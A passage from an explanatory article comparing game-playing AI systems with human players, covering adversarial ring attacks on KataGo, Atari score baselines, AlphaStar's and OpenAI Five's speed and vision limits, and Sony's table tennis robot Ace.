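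The attacker is nevertheless bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Elo ratings cannot represent these results because they put all players on a single scale of strength, while here a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. From the 97.3% result alone, the Elo formula would place the attacker about 620 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every professional.

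In games reported in 2023, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, used the same trick without a computer's help. After studying the attacker's games, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

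Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used the ring trick against several other programs. DeepMind never released AlphaGo for outsiders to test, but Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to beat a private copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games. It is unclear whether that copy, which used 800 visits per move, was superhuman.

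### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the program's self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker was losing almost every game. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired KataGo, it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair again after it had run for longer, along with two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network, because Wu had suggested that KataGo's type judged groups of stones too locally to cope with large rings. They trained a new attacker against each finished defence.

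| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, 5 months | 47% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, 12 months | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, 17 months | 75% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 4,096 |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The rise from 47% to 75% suggests that longer practice was not closing the gap, though it does not show that practice made KataGo weaker, since each attacker had a different training history. The attackers that beat these three versions took only 9% to 13% as much computing power to train as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

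The defences had some effect. An attacker trained from an early starting point against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Every defence worked well against attacks KataGo had already seen. But KataGo did not carry over what it had learned to the new rings, even though they look to a person like minor variations on the old one.

Since a different type of network had the same flaw, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only opponents that evaluate positions as it does may rarely reach a position that both sides misjudge, and when it does, neither side exploits the mistake. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo against earlier versions of itself to avoid a related problem, but those versions still came from the same training.

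No one appears to have published a complete fix since then. Tseng and colleagues mention a program combining both types of network that resisted ring attacks better, but not fully. In December 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis on training more reliable agents, still cited the win rate of over 97% as an example of how vulnerable such programs can be.

### Is losing to a surprise so unusual?

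Researchers distinguish a system's average-case performance, against the opponents it normally meets, from its worst-case performance, against an opponent looking for a flaw. KataGo is superhuman only in the average case. As far as Wang and colleagues know, professionals and enthusiasts used it for years without finding the ring trick, so even a long record of wins was weak evidence about its worst-case performance.

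In defence of Go programs, human champions also lose to surprises. Chess players prepare unexpected openings, and Deep Blue's team prepared some for Kasparov. The attacker in the KataGo experiments also had the advantage of a million practice games, more than five of the lifetimes above, against copies of KataGo that never learned from a loss during that practice. Nobody can practise that way against a human champion, so we don't know what traps such a search would find.

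This is a fair point about how Wang and colleagues found the flaw, but it does not excuse the mistake. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness. A program fails it if an observer who knows everything about a game could hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill, who doesn't know what will happen next, and that person would consistently and deliberately do much better. A champion caught by a new opening usually faces a problem that an ordinary player could not have solved either. But KataGo loses its ring of stones in positions where amateurs find the right move almost every time. None of the repaired programs met the standard.

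People also adapt. A champion who lost a large group this way would probably be wary of rings in the next game, whereas the program Pelrine played repeatedly lost to the same trick. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, letting a program keep learning while opponents probe it for weaknesses, which would make the comparison with a human champion fairer.

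## Atari games: scores compared with a human tester

In most Atari games, the program and the person play separately rather than against each other as in chess and Go. Researchers compare their scores, so the result depends on whose scores they use. DeepMind set the usual standard with the deep Q-network (DQN), a program it developed between 2013 and 2015. DQN learned 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, using only the screen's pixels and the score. It learned each game separately, but with the same learning method, network design and settings. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, and reported that the two played at a comparable level.

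DQN's network estimates how much reward each joystick action will eventually bring. Each action it takes gives it a slightly better estimate to learn from:

target = reward just received + γ × (highest estimate for any action on the next screen)

The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so distant rewards count for less. Training moves the network's original estimate closer to the target. Consecutive screens are too alike to make good training examples, so DQN stores its past play and learns from random samples of it. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN's scores got much worse without this step. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, DQN learned to dig a tunnel around the side so the ball would destroy the bricks from behind.

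### Turning scores into percentages

A good score is about 20 in Pong and tens of thousands in Seaquest. To compare games, DeepMind used the human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0% and the tester at 100%:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports scores for random play, a human tester and an agent. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 30.5 and the agent 414.1. The agent's human-normalised score is (414.1 − 1.7) ÷ (30.5 − 1.7) = 14.32, or 1,432%. In Private Eye, random play scored 24.9, the tester 69,571.3 and the agent 96.7, which gives a human-normalised score of 0.1%. The mean for the two games is 716%, although the agent had learned almost nothing about Private Eye.

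The highest possible percentage also varies by game. Nobody can score more than 21 in Pong, so even a perfect player gets only 118%. A perfect score in Boxing is worth about 830%, because the tester scored only 12 out of 100.

Researchers therefore usually report the median as well, since one huge score hardly affects it. On 26 of the Atari games, DQN had a mean of 220% but a median of 96%. The median fits DeepMind's description of DQN as comparable to the tester much better than the mean does. But very low scores hardly affect the median either, so an agent could fail completely at almost half the games and still have a median well above 100%.

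### Agent57 and the hardest games

By 2019 the best agents beat the tester at about 50 of the 57 games that had become the standard set. One was MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns to predict how a game will unfold instead of being given the rules. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) point out in *Agent57* that MuZero scored 27,469% in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture. They added a capped score, which counts anything above 100% as 100% and negative scores as zero before taking the mean. An agent can average 100% only if it at least equals the tester in every game.

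| Agent | Mean | Median | Capped mean | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 5,662% | 2,382% | 89.9% | 51 of 57 |
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 100% | 57 of 57 |

Agent57, DeepMind's program, was the first to beat the tester at all 57 games. MuZero still had the higher mean and median.

Some of the last games were hard because rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before scoring, so an agent that learns only from its score has nothing to learn from at first. Agent57 gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. It learns 32 ways of playing, some that mostly explore and some that mostly pursue points, and a controller picks one for each game based on their recent scores.

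Skiing was hard because the reward comes only at the end, when the game adds five seconds for every gate the player missed. A penalty 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 90% with a factor of 0.9999. Agent57's ways of playing use discount factors across this whole range, so it could use a high one for Skiing without making its learning unstable in other games.

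Agent57 passed the tester in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion frames to do so in Skiing. At the console's 60 frames a second, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of continuous play, compared with the tester's two hours. Later agents learned faster. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced an agent called MEME, which scored about 41,000 in Alien after 200 million frames. The tester had scored about 7,100, and Agent57 about 3,100 after a billion frames. Cutting 78 billion frames 200-fold would still leave 390 million, or 75 days of play.

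### Scores against world records

Even before Agent57, some researchers doubted that the tester was a high enough standard. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) collected world records for 58 games and called the tester's scores a "beginner" baseline. A professional tester with two hours of practice at a game is still a beginner at it. The last column below shows how much of the gap between random play and the record the tester covered.

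| Game | Random play | Tester | World record | Tester's share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | −16,268 | −4,337 | −3,272 | 92% |
| Pong | −20 | 15 | 21 | 85% |
| Private Eye | 34 | 69,571 | 101,800 | 68% |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 30.5 | 864 | 3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 243 | 6,952 | 290,090 | 2% |
| Video Pinball | 15,721 | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | 0.002% |

Beating the tester is therefore a demanding standard in Skiing but a very low one in Video Pinball. On the usual human-normalised scale, the record holders' scores have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Video Pinball alone accounts for about 85% of that mean, because the formula divides by the tester's margin over random play, which was very small in that game.

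Toromanoff and colleagues then rescored agents with the human record as 100%. Rainbow, a program that added six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200% against the tester, but the same scores gave it a median of 4.2% against the records. It beat the record in two games. A stronger version, Rainbow-IQN, had a median of 3.1% and a mean of 30.9%, and beat 4 of the 58 records. Its median was lower than the original Rainbow's partly because the researchers used stricter rules. They made the console repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so that it could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. They also gave it no signal when it lost a life and made it choose from all 18 joystick actions, including any that do nothing in a given game.

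The four wins depended on how long the agent could play. With a limit of five minutes per game, Rainbow-IQN beat no records, and with 30 minutes it beat one. Without a limit, it was still scoring after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids. People set many of the records over several hours, so a short limit puts the agent at a disadvantage, but no person could play for 100 hours without rest.

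These agents fell short partly because of what they learned to maximise. DQN and Rainbow clip every reward to between −1 and 1, which makes training steadier but removes the difference between small and large rewards. In Bowling, the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In Bank Heist, it kept collecting the same bonus until time ran out.

Agent57 came too late for this comparison, but *Human-level Atari 200x faster* gives its scores after 90 billion frames. In the first twelve games of the paper's alphabetical list, Alien to Boxing, Agent57 always beat the tester but beat the 2019 record in only three: Assault, Battle Zone and, by less than 1%, Alien. In Boxing it came within a tenth of a point of a perfect score. In Asteroids it scored more than twice as much as the tester but only 1% of the record. Twelve games are a small sample, and a time limit may explain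 some of the low scores, but the choice of baseline clearly matters for the strongest agents too. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also argues that such agents were far from superhuman, and recommends world records as the standard.

World records may be too strict a baseline, however, because a record is the best game anyone has reported, while Rainbow-IQN's scores are averages over 100 games. A fairer comparison would use the record holders' average scores or the agent's best score.

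### Two hours of practice

Atari 100k limits an agent to 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step lasts four frames, so the agent plays each game for just under two hours, about as long as the human tester practised. A milestone on this test is therefore reached within a human limit on the amount of play, but with no limit on computing power.

SimPLe, the program that introduced the test in 2019, had a median of 14%. In 2021, Ye and colleagues' agent, EfficientZero, was the first to beat the tester on both averages, with a mean of 194% and a median of 109%. It used one five-hundredth as much play as DQN.

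EfficientZero is a version of MuZero with three changes for learning from little data. First, it predicts what the next screen will contain, as a list of several hundred numbers, and learns from the difference between its prediction and the actual screen. The score alone supplies only one number per step, which is often zero. Second, it predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one, because the total is easier to predict. In Pong, for example, it is easier to see that the paddle will miss the ball than to say exactly when. Third, it corrects for stored games from when the agent played worse, by using shorter stretches of older games and running a new search from the point where each stretch ends. Removing the first change lowered the median from 109% to 34%, removing the second lowered it to 55%, and removing the third lowered it to 84%.

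EfficientZero was human-level on average, but its play was very uneven. It beat the tester in only 14 of the 26 games and scored under 10% in six of the others. Without Breakout, its mean would fall from 194% to 145%. Its median is the midpoint between its scores in Pong (116%) and Q*bert (102%), so slightly worse play in a few games would have put the median below 100%. Its capped mean, calculated from the published scores, is about 63%.

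The Decoder reports that a later agent, BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), also averaged above the tester after two hours of play. BBF learns directly from rewards without a model of the game, and needs much less computing power than older methods. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended EfficientZero's approach to tasks with continuous movements, such as controlling a simulated robot.

These results give several dates for reaching human level at Atari:

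| Year | Agent | Result against the tester | Play per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DQN | Comparable level across 49 games | about 39 days |
| 2020 | Agent57 | Above in all 57 games | up to 41 years |
| 2021 | EfficientZero | Above on average in 26 games, and in 14 individually | about 2 hours |

On the 26 games in Atari 100k, programs first roughly matched the tester's median score in 2015 with no limit on practice, and in 2021 with only as much practice as the tester had. This six-year gap does not apply to Agent57's result, because Atari 100k includes only three of the ten games that Badia and colleagues picked out as especially hard for machines. Those three are Freeway, Pong and Private Eye; Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing are among those left out. EfficientZero had much less practice than Agent57, but it also played an easier set of games.

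### What still differs after equal practice

Atari 100k's limit on game experience excludes the years in which people learn that keys open doors and skulls are dangerous. In River Raid, a player can shoot fuel containers for points or fly over them to refuel. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents did not recognise the fuel as useful and soon died. The limit would also exclude anything an agent learned beforehand from videos of other games, so a future agent could start with knowledge closer to the tester's without breaking the limit.

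The limit also does not account for the advantages machines have. EfficientZero can go back over its stored games many times, and it searches through possible futures before acting. The test also pauses while EfficientZero chooses each action, as the games did for EMPA.

To remove that pause, Javed, Modayil and colleagues built a robot that watches a screen through a camera and moves a real joystick (*Physical Atari*, 2026). The robot takes about 165 milliseconds to respond, close to a human reaction time, plus whatever time the agent needs to choose an action. The agent improved at all six games they tried within five and a half hours. When they moved the trained agent to another robot of the same design, it did worse in every game. In Pong, it moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. It regained some of its skill after more practice on the new robot. Javed and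 colleagues measured average reward per step instead of final scores, so their results do not show whether the agent could match the tester.

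## StarCraft II and Dota 2: speed, sight and control

Chess and Go players take turns, and most Atari tests pause while the agent chooses an action. Real-time games keep running, so winning depends on what players can see and how quickly they can act, as well as on their judgement. People see only the part of the map that fits on their screen, can give a limited number of commands a minute, and need a fraction of a second to respond to anything new. A program connected directly to the game has much looser limits unless its designers tighten them. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, argue that StarCraft's makers designed it with human limits in mind, so removing those limits changes the nature of the game.

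In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg. The races have different units and need different strategies, so professionals tend to specialise in one. Players may command hundreds of units, and they see enemy units only when their own are close enough. The most successful earlier programs watched the whole map or gave commands at an inhuman speed of tens of thousands a minute, yet Vinyals and colleagues report that none had beaten even a strong casual player.

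### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar is DeepMind's StarCraft II program. The version in the 2019 paper first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to place it above 84% of ranked players. It then improved by playing other versions of itself. Ordinary self-play works badly in StarCraft because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a program that learns to beat the newest strategy may forget how to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore kept a league of almost 900 saved versions and chose many of the opponents by this rule:

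chance of playing opponent B ∝ (1 − chance of beating B)^p

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". A larger p concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. The program never plays an opponent that it always beats. The league also included exploiters, programs trained to find weaknesses in the others, much as researchers later trained an attacker against KataGo.

AlphaStar depended on human games far more than the Go programs did. In shorter training runs, the best version reached a rating of 1,540, on a scale where a player that never acts is rated 0. A version trained without human games reached 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. An untrained program that picks commands at random will almost never produce the long sequence needed to build aircraft and fight well with them, so it can't learn that aircraft are worth building.

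### The closed matches and MaNa's win

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's January 2019 post, *AlphaStar*, describes MaNa as one of the ten strongest Protoss players. TLO specialises in Zerg but played Protoss because this version of AlphaStar could play only that race. It was also limited to one map.

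AlphaStar received the details of every visible unit on the map at once, while TLO and MaNa had to move a camera around it and decide what to watch. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that DeepMind gave AlphaStar this wider view mostly to save computation.

The players' speed caused more argument. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, which made the program look slow. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, which register many commands, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes been faster than either player's.

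A program's average command rate is a poor measure of how fast it plays in short bursts. A program that gives 200 commands a minute for nine-tenths of a game and 1,000 a minute for the remaining tenth, during the fighting, averages only 280. Yet it controls its army in battle, where speed matters most, at a rate few people could match. A program also clicks exactly where it aims, so each click may achieve more than a person's.

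DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live exhibition game. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar had lost as soon as it was without one of its superhuman advantages. But the new version had also trained for only seven days, and one game is too few to tell which caused the loss. Playing through a camera made AlphaStar only slightly weaker by DeepMind's internal ratings. The camera made a moderate difference in a later test of versions that had only imitated people, which beat the game's "elite" computer opponent 96% of the time without it and 87% with it.

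DeepMind concluded in January that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than its click rate, reactions or view of the map. The internal ratings give some support to the claim about the view. The claim about click rate relied largely on the averages, and the clarification about bursts weakens it considerably.

AI Impacts found the comparison hard enough that Korzekwa wrote a separate post on its "unexpected difficulty". In his summary, he does not take the 5–0 result as proof that AlphaStar was generally a better player than MaNa.

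### AlphaStar under human limits

The version of AlphaStar that DeepMind published in October 2019 had limits on view, speed and reaction time, which DeepMind had worked out with professional players and the game's makers. It played all three races, with a separate network for each.

AlphaStar now saw full details only within a camera view that it had to move. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera moves, or 264 a minute. DeepMind explained in its October announcement that choosing a unit, a command and a target counted as one action for AlphaStar but as up to three in the game's own counter. The cap allowed up to 792 actions per minute by the game's count.

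The game also reports effective actions per minute, which is meant to exclude redundant clicks. The table compares AlphaStar with people in games on the public server. The peak is the rate that players exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | People, average | AlphaStar, peak | People, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
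| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar averaged slightly more actions per minute than human players but had much lower peaks, the reverse of the complaint about the closed matches. Its highest reading was 823, slightly above the 792 that the cap should allow, though Vinyals and colleagues warn that it is difficult to convert between the two ways of counting actions.

AlphaStar's reaction time included any wait until it next looked at the game, plus about 110 milliseconds (ms) to process what it saw and act. It decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 ms later, and couldn't respond to anything new until then. If something unexpected happened halfway through an average wait, AlphaStar would respond after about 185 + 110 = 295 ms.

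AlphaStar still received a list of units, whereas people have to recognise them on a screen. It could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, and outside the camera view it could pick locations more precisely than a person can. TLO thought its control was excellent but not beyond what a human could in theory achieve, and called the games very fair. He consulted on the project and co-wrote the paper, so his opinion is informed but not independent. The limits did not cover practice either. Even in the early version, each agent had up to 200 years of playing time, and the later version trained for 44 days instead of 14.

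DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's public server, under anonymous accounts. It won 25 of its last 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg, which put all three versions in Grandmaster, the top league. On average, they ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players.

One of those people was probably TLO, whose rating was 6,336. AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. The server's rating system predicts results approximately like this:

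chance of winning = Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) ÷ 568)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value, so equal ratings give 50%. By this formula, TLO would beat the Protoss version 54% of the time, the Terran version 69% and the Zerg version 81%. Thirty games leave each rating quite uncertain. Still, an earlier AlphaStar with a whole-map view and looser speed limits had beaten TLO 5–0 when he was playing his second-best race. A longer-trained AlphaStar under stricter limits was rated slightly below him. Its Battle.net results show that it was better than nearly all StarCraft II players, but not that it was superhuman.

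DeepMind also learned little from the ladder about AlphaStar's worst-case performance. Opponents did not know whom they were facing, so they could not study its habits and plan against them the way Pelrine did with KataGo. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this, and MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI made different choices for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy a structure in each other's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, controlled each of its five heroes with a separate copy of the same network.

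In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues explain that OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values describing the game at every step, whereas human players look at a screen. Drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computing needed, and they wanted to study strategy more than vision. The data left out a few things that human players can find out, but gave the program everything else at once. Berner and colleagues did not think these differences biased the comparison much, though they describe no test of this. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero every four frames, or 7.5 times a second, so it was limited to 450 actions a minute per hero.

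OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2. It could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time. Some of its decisions, including the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, followed hand-written rules.

OpenAI's programs failed to beat professionals at a cut-down version of Dota 2 in 2018, as Rock Paper Shotgun recalled. OpenAI continued training, for ten months in total, and on 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to nil. The game was again cut down, and OG could choose from only a small fraction of the usual heroes, which probably made some of their knowledge of the game useless.

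OpenAI knew that two games could not show how OpenAI Five would handle unusual play, so it opened the program to the public for four days. The program played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before the fighting began. Without those games, its win rate drops only to 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117).

Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five in a total of 42 games, so at least one team won more than once. This is better evidence about worst-case performance than AlphaStar's ladder games, because the public knew what they were playing and could try again. Four days is still a short time to look for a flaw, given how long KataGo's flaw went unnoticed.

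### Changing one limit at a time

None of these matches can show how much of a machine's success came from its speed or its view of the game, because the two sides differed in too many ways. A more direct test is to change only one of the machine's limits and see whether it plays worse.

Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar under different caps on actions and rated them in games against other AlphaStar programs, using only Protoss and one map.

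| Cap on actions, relative to AlphaStar's | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No cap | 1,392 |

Halving the speed limit made almost no difference to AlphaStar's performance, so it was not winning these games by using all the speed it was allowed. Cutting the limit to a tenth made it much worse. Surprisingly, raising the limit also made it worse, although a faster program could in principle play exactly as the slower one did. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that the faster version spent its training perfecting the control of individual units and learned fewer strategies. Similarly, TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that before DeepMind restricted the program's speed, it often favoured a single unit and one perfectly executed attack, and that its play soon became more varied afterwards.

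The table therefore reflects the effect of speed on learning as well as on play. With more training, the uncapped version might have learned the same strategies and overtaken the others. The games were also between programs, so the ratings do not measure how much extra speed would help against a person.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) separated the two effects by restricting agents after training. Their agents played a version of Quake III Arena, a shooting game seen through the player's eyes, in which teams try to carry off each other's flag. Players can send an opponent back to base by tagging them with a kind of gun. The agents saw only the screen, at a lower resolution than people did. Against 40 experienced players of such games, a pair of agents captured on average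 16 more flags per game than a pair of people.

The agents succeeded in 80% of their tagging attempts, compared with 48% for people, and first tried to tag a new opponent after 258 ms, compared with 559 ms. At long range they were much worse than people, perhaps because they saw a blurrier picture. Jaderberg and colleagues then made the trained agents less accurate and had them play against the game's scripted opponents. The agents won less often as a result. With roughly human accuracy, they still won more often than people did, though their average lead in flags was about the same.

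Slowing the agents down had less effect. Their win rate did not change until successful tags took longer than 375 ms on average, and it fell to 85% at 448 ms. People took 627 ms by the same measure, so the slowed agents were still much faster. The agents did not need all of their advantage in reaction time to keep winning, but these results do not show whether they would have done so without any of it.

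Restricting one of a trained agent's abilities shows how much its way of playing depends on that ability. The test probably underestimates how well the agent could do without it, because the agent had no chance to learn to plan around the restriction, as people with slow reactions do. Jaderberg and colleagues also reported accuracy and speed separately. An agent might cope with either lower accuracy or slower reactions but fail with both, since quick reactions can make up for missed shots.

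Two professional games testers also beat the Quake agents by learning their usual routes. They played repeatedly on one fixed map, drew maps of the routes, and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. After six hours they were winning consistently, but when the map changed every game they won only 25% of the time. The agents reacted just as quickly on the fixed map, so speed did not protect them against players who knew their routes.

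*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained to play Blade & Soul, a two-player fighting game. The agents acted with an average delay of 230 ms to match the reaction time of professionals, and both sides used the same type of character with the same skills. The agents won 21 of 34 games (62%) against five professionals, but only three of the seven in a live event. Oh and colleagues kept the delay fixed, so they could not measure its effect, but it makes the wins harder to attribute to quick reactions.

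The delay did not account for another human limit, the need for short breaks between exchanges of blows. Oh and colleagues had trained three agents with different styles, all with the same delay. The aggressive one won 11 of its 12 games, while the balanced and defensive ones won 10 of 22 between them. In interviews after the preliminary games, Oh and colleagues learned that people often need these breaks, which the aggressive agent never allowed.

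## Table tennis and running: robots against athletes

RoboCup, an international robotics competition, aims to produce a team of robots that can beat the world's best human football team by 2050. A robot goalkeeper as big as the goal or a cannon that fired the ball into the corner would make this much easier, but winning that way would not be impressive. Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) use such examples in *The human in the loop* to explain why a physical sport needs more rules than chess or Go, where a win counted however the computer chose its moves.

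Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010), in *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, had already tried to work out what makes a game football. As Rossi and colleagues summarise their proposal, a robot player must not be so fast, strong or precise that it no longer counts as human-like. Teammates must differ somewhat in ability, and may communicate only by sounds that people can hear. Robots should win at the same sport people play, so the 2050 goal has to be met within human limits on speed, strength, precision and communication.

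RoboCup's leagues apply such limits unevenly. The Humanoid League limits each robot to two cameras and bans laser rangefinders because people have no equivalent sense. Robots in the Middle Size League roll on wheels and communicate over WiFi. Under the plan in RoboCup MSL (2025), they will keep these advantages until they can give people an attractive, evenly matched game. That seems sensible while the robots are losing. The league's champions play a human team every year, but they didn't score a goal until 2014 and had still not won by 2024.

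Peter Stone is now chief scientist at Sony AI, whose table tennis robot, Ace, plays well enough for these limits to matter.

### How Ace plays

A table tennis ball can travel at more than 20 metres a second and spin more than 160 times a second. Robots have played the game since 1983, but Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) notes that researchers often tested them against beginners or amateurs, with modified equipment that limited the ball's speed and spin. The robot Ace plays with standard equipment and rules.

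The table tennis robot Ace locates the ball to within millimetres by combining the views of nine cameras around the court, each taking 200 pictures a second. Spin is harder to measure, because a ball spinning 160 times a second makes four-fifths of a turn between pictures, which looks the same as a fifth of a turn in the opposite direction. Ace therefore has three separate gaze units, which follow the ball with moving mirrors and a telephoto lens and use its printed logo to measure the spin. Their sensors register only changes in brightness and can take up to 700 spin measurements a second, at which rate the same ball makes less than a quarter of a turn between measurements.

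Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts Ace's total delay at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 milliseconds for elite players. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 40 centimetres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres during a player's. The latter is well over the length of the table, so people can only return such shots by anticipating them.

Ace's arm has two sliding joints and six rotating ones. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, said in Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) that eight joints were the minimum for competitive shots. Three control the racket's position, two its angle, and three the speed and strength of the shot. According to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, Ace can adjust its swing 1,000 times a second and return balls at up to 19.6 metres a second. It serves with one arm, using a cup that holds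 the ball.

Ace learned its strokes by reinforcement learning in a simulator, starting from situations recorded in human games. One network, the policy, controls the arm using the kind of imperfect sensor data it will receive in a match. A second network, the critic, estimates how well the policy is doing, and during training it also receives exact information about the simulated ball, which no real camera could supply. The policy therefore gets better feedback without relying on information it won't have in a match. Dürr had not expected this approach to work on a physical robot.

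Sony AI then transferred the policy to the real arm without further training. This works only if the simulator is accurate, and the engineers found some of its errors only when Ace played stronger people. The simulator had overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, for example, so some of Ace's returns landed on the simulated table but flew past the end of the real one.

### Ace against elite and professional players

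In April 2025, Sony's table tennis robot Ace played five elite players and two professionals from the Japanese league. The elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week. Ace beat three of them and lost to both professionals. It won 7 of 13 individual games against the elite players and 1 of 7 against the professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. This puts it at about the level of the elite players and clearly below the professionals.

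Sony AI (2026) also reports that Ace won 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who won eight that way in total. Ace returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians (about 72 turns) a second, which is less than half the rate the strongest spins can reach.

Ace beat its first professional in December 2025 but lost to another in the same set of matches. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) then describes nine sessions against eight professionals, none of whom had experience with Ace before their first session. The matches were best of three games.

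| Date in 2026 | Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| 26 February | Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75% | No |
| 4 March | Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |
| 18 March | Shiomi | 32 (women) | 100% | No |
| 18 March | Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| 25 March | Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
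| 25 March | Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| 21 April | Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |

Ace beat seven of the eight players at least once, which is a large improvement in a year. But these are Sony AI's own figures, and five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires. The players' rankings are also career bests. Miu Hirano, for example, reached fifth in 2017 but was 31st when she lost.

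Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Its results against women are consistent with her guess, though the highest-ranked player it had beaten, Miyuu Kihara, was 26th at the time. Her estimate for men looks generous, since Ace lost all its matches against a player who had never ranked above 296th.

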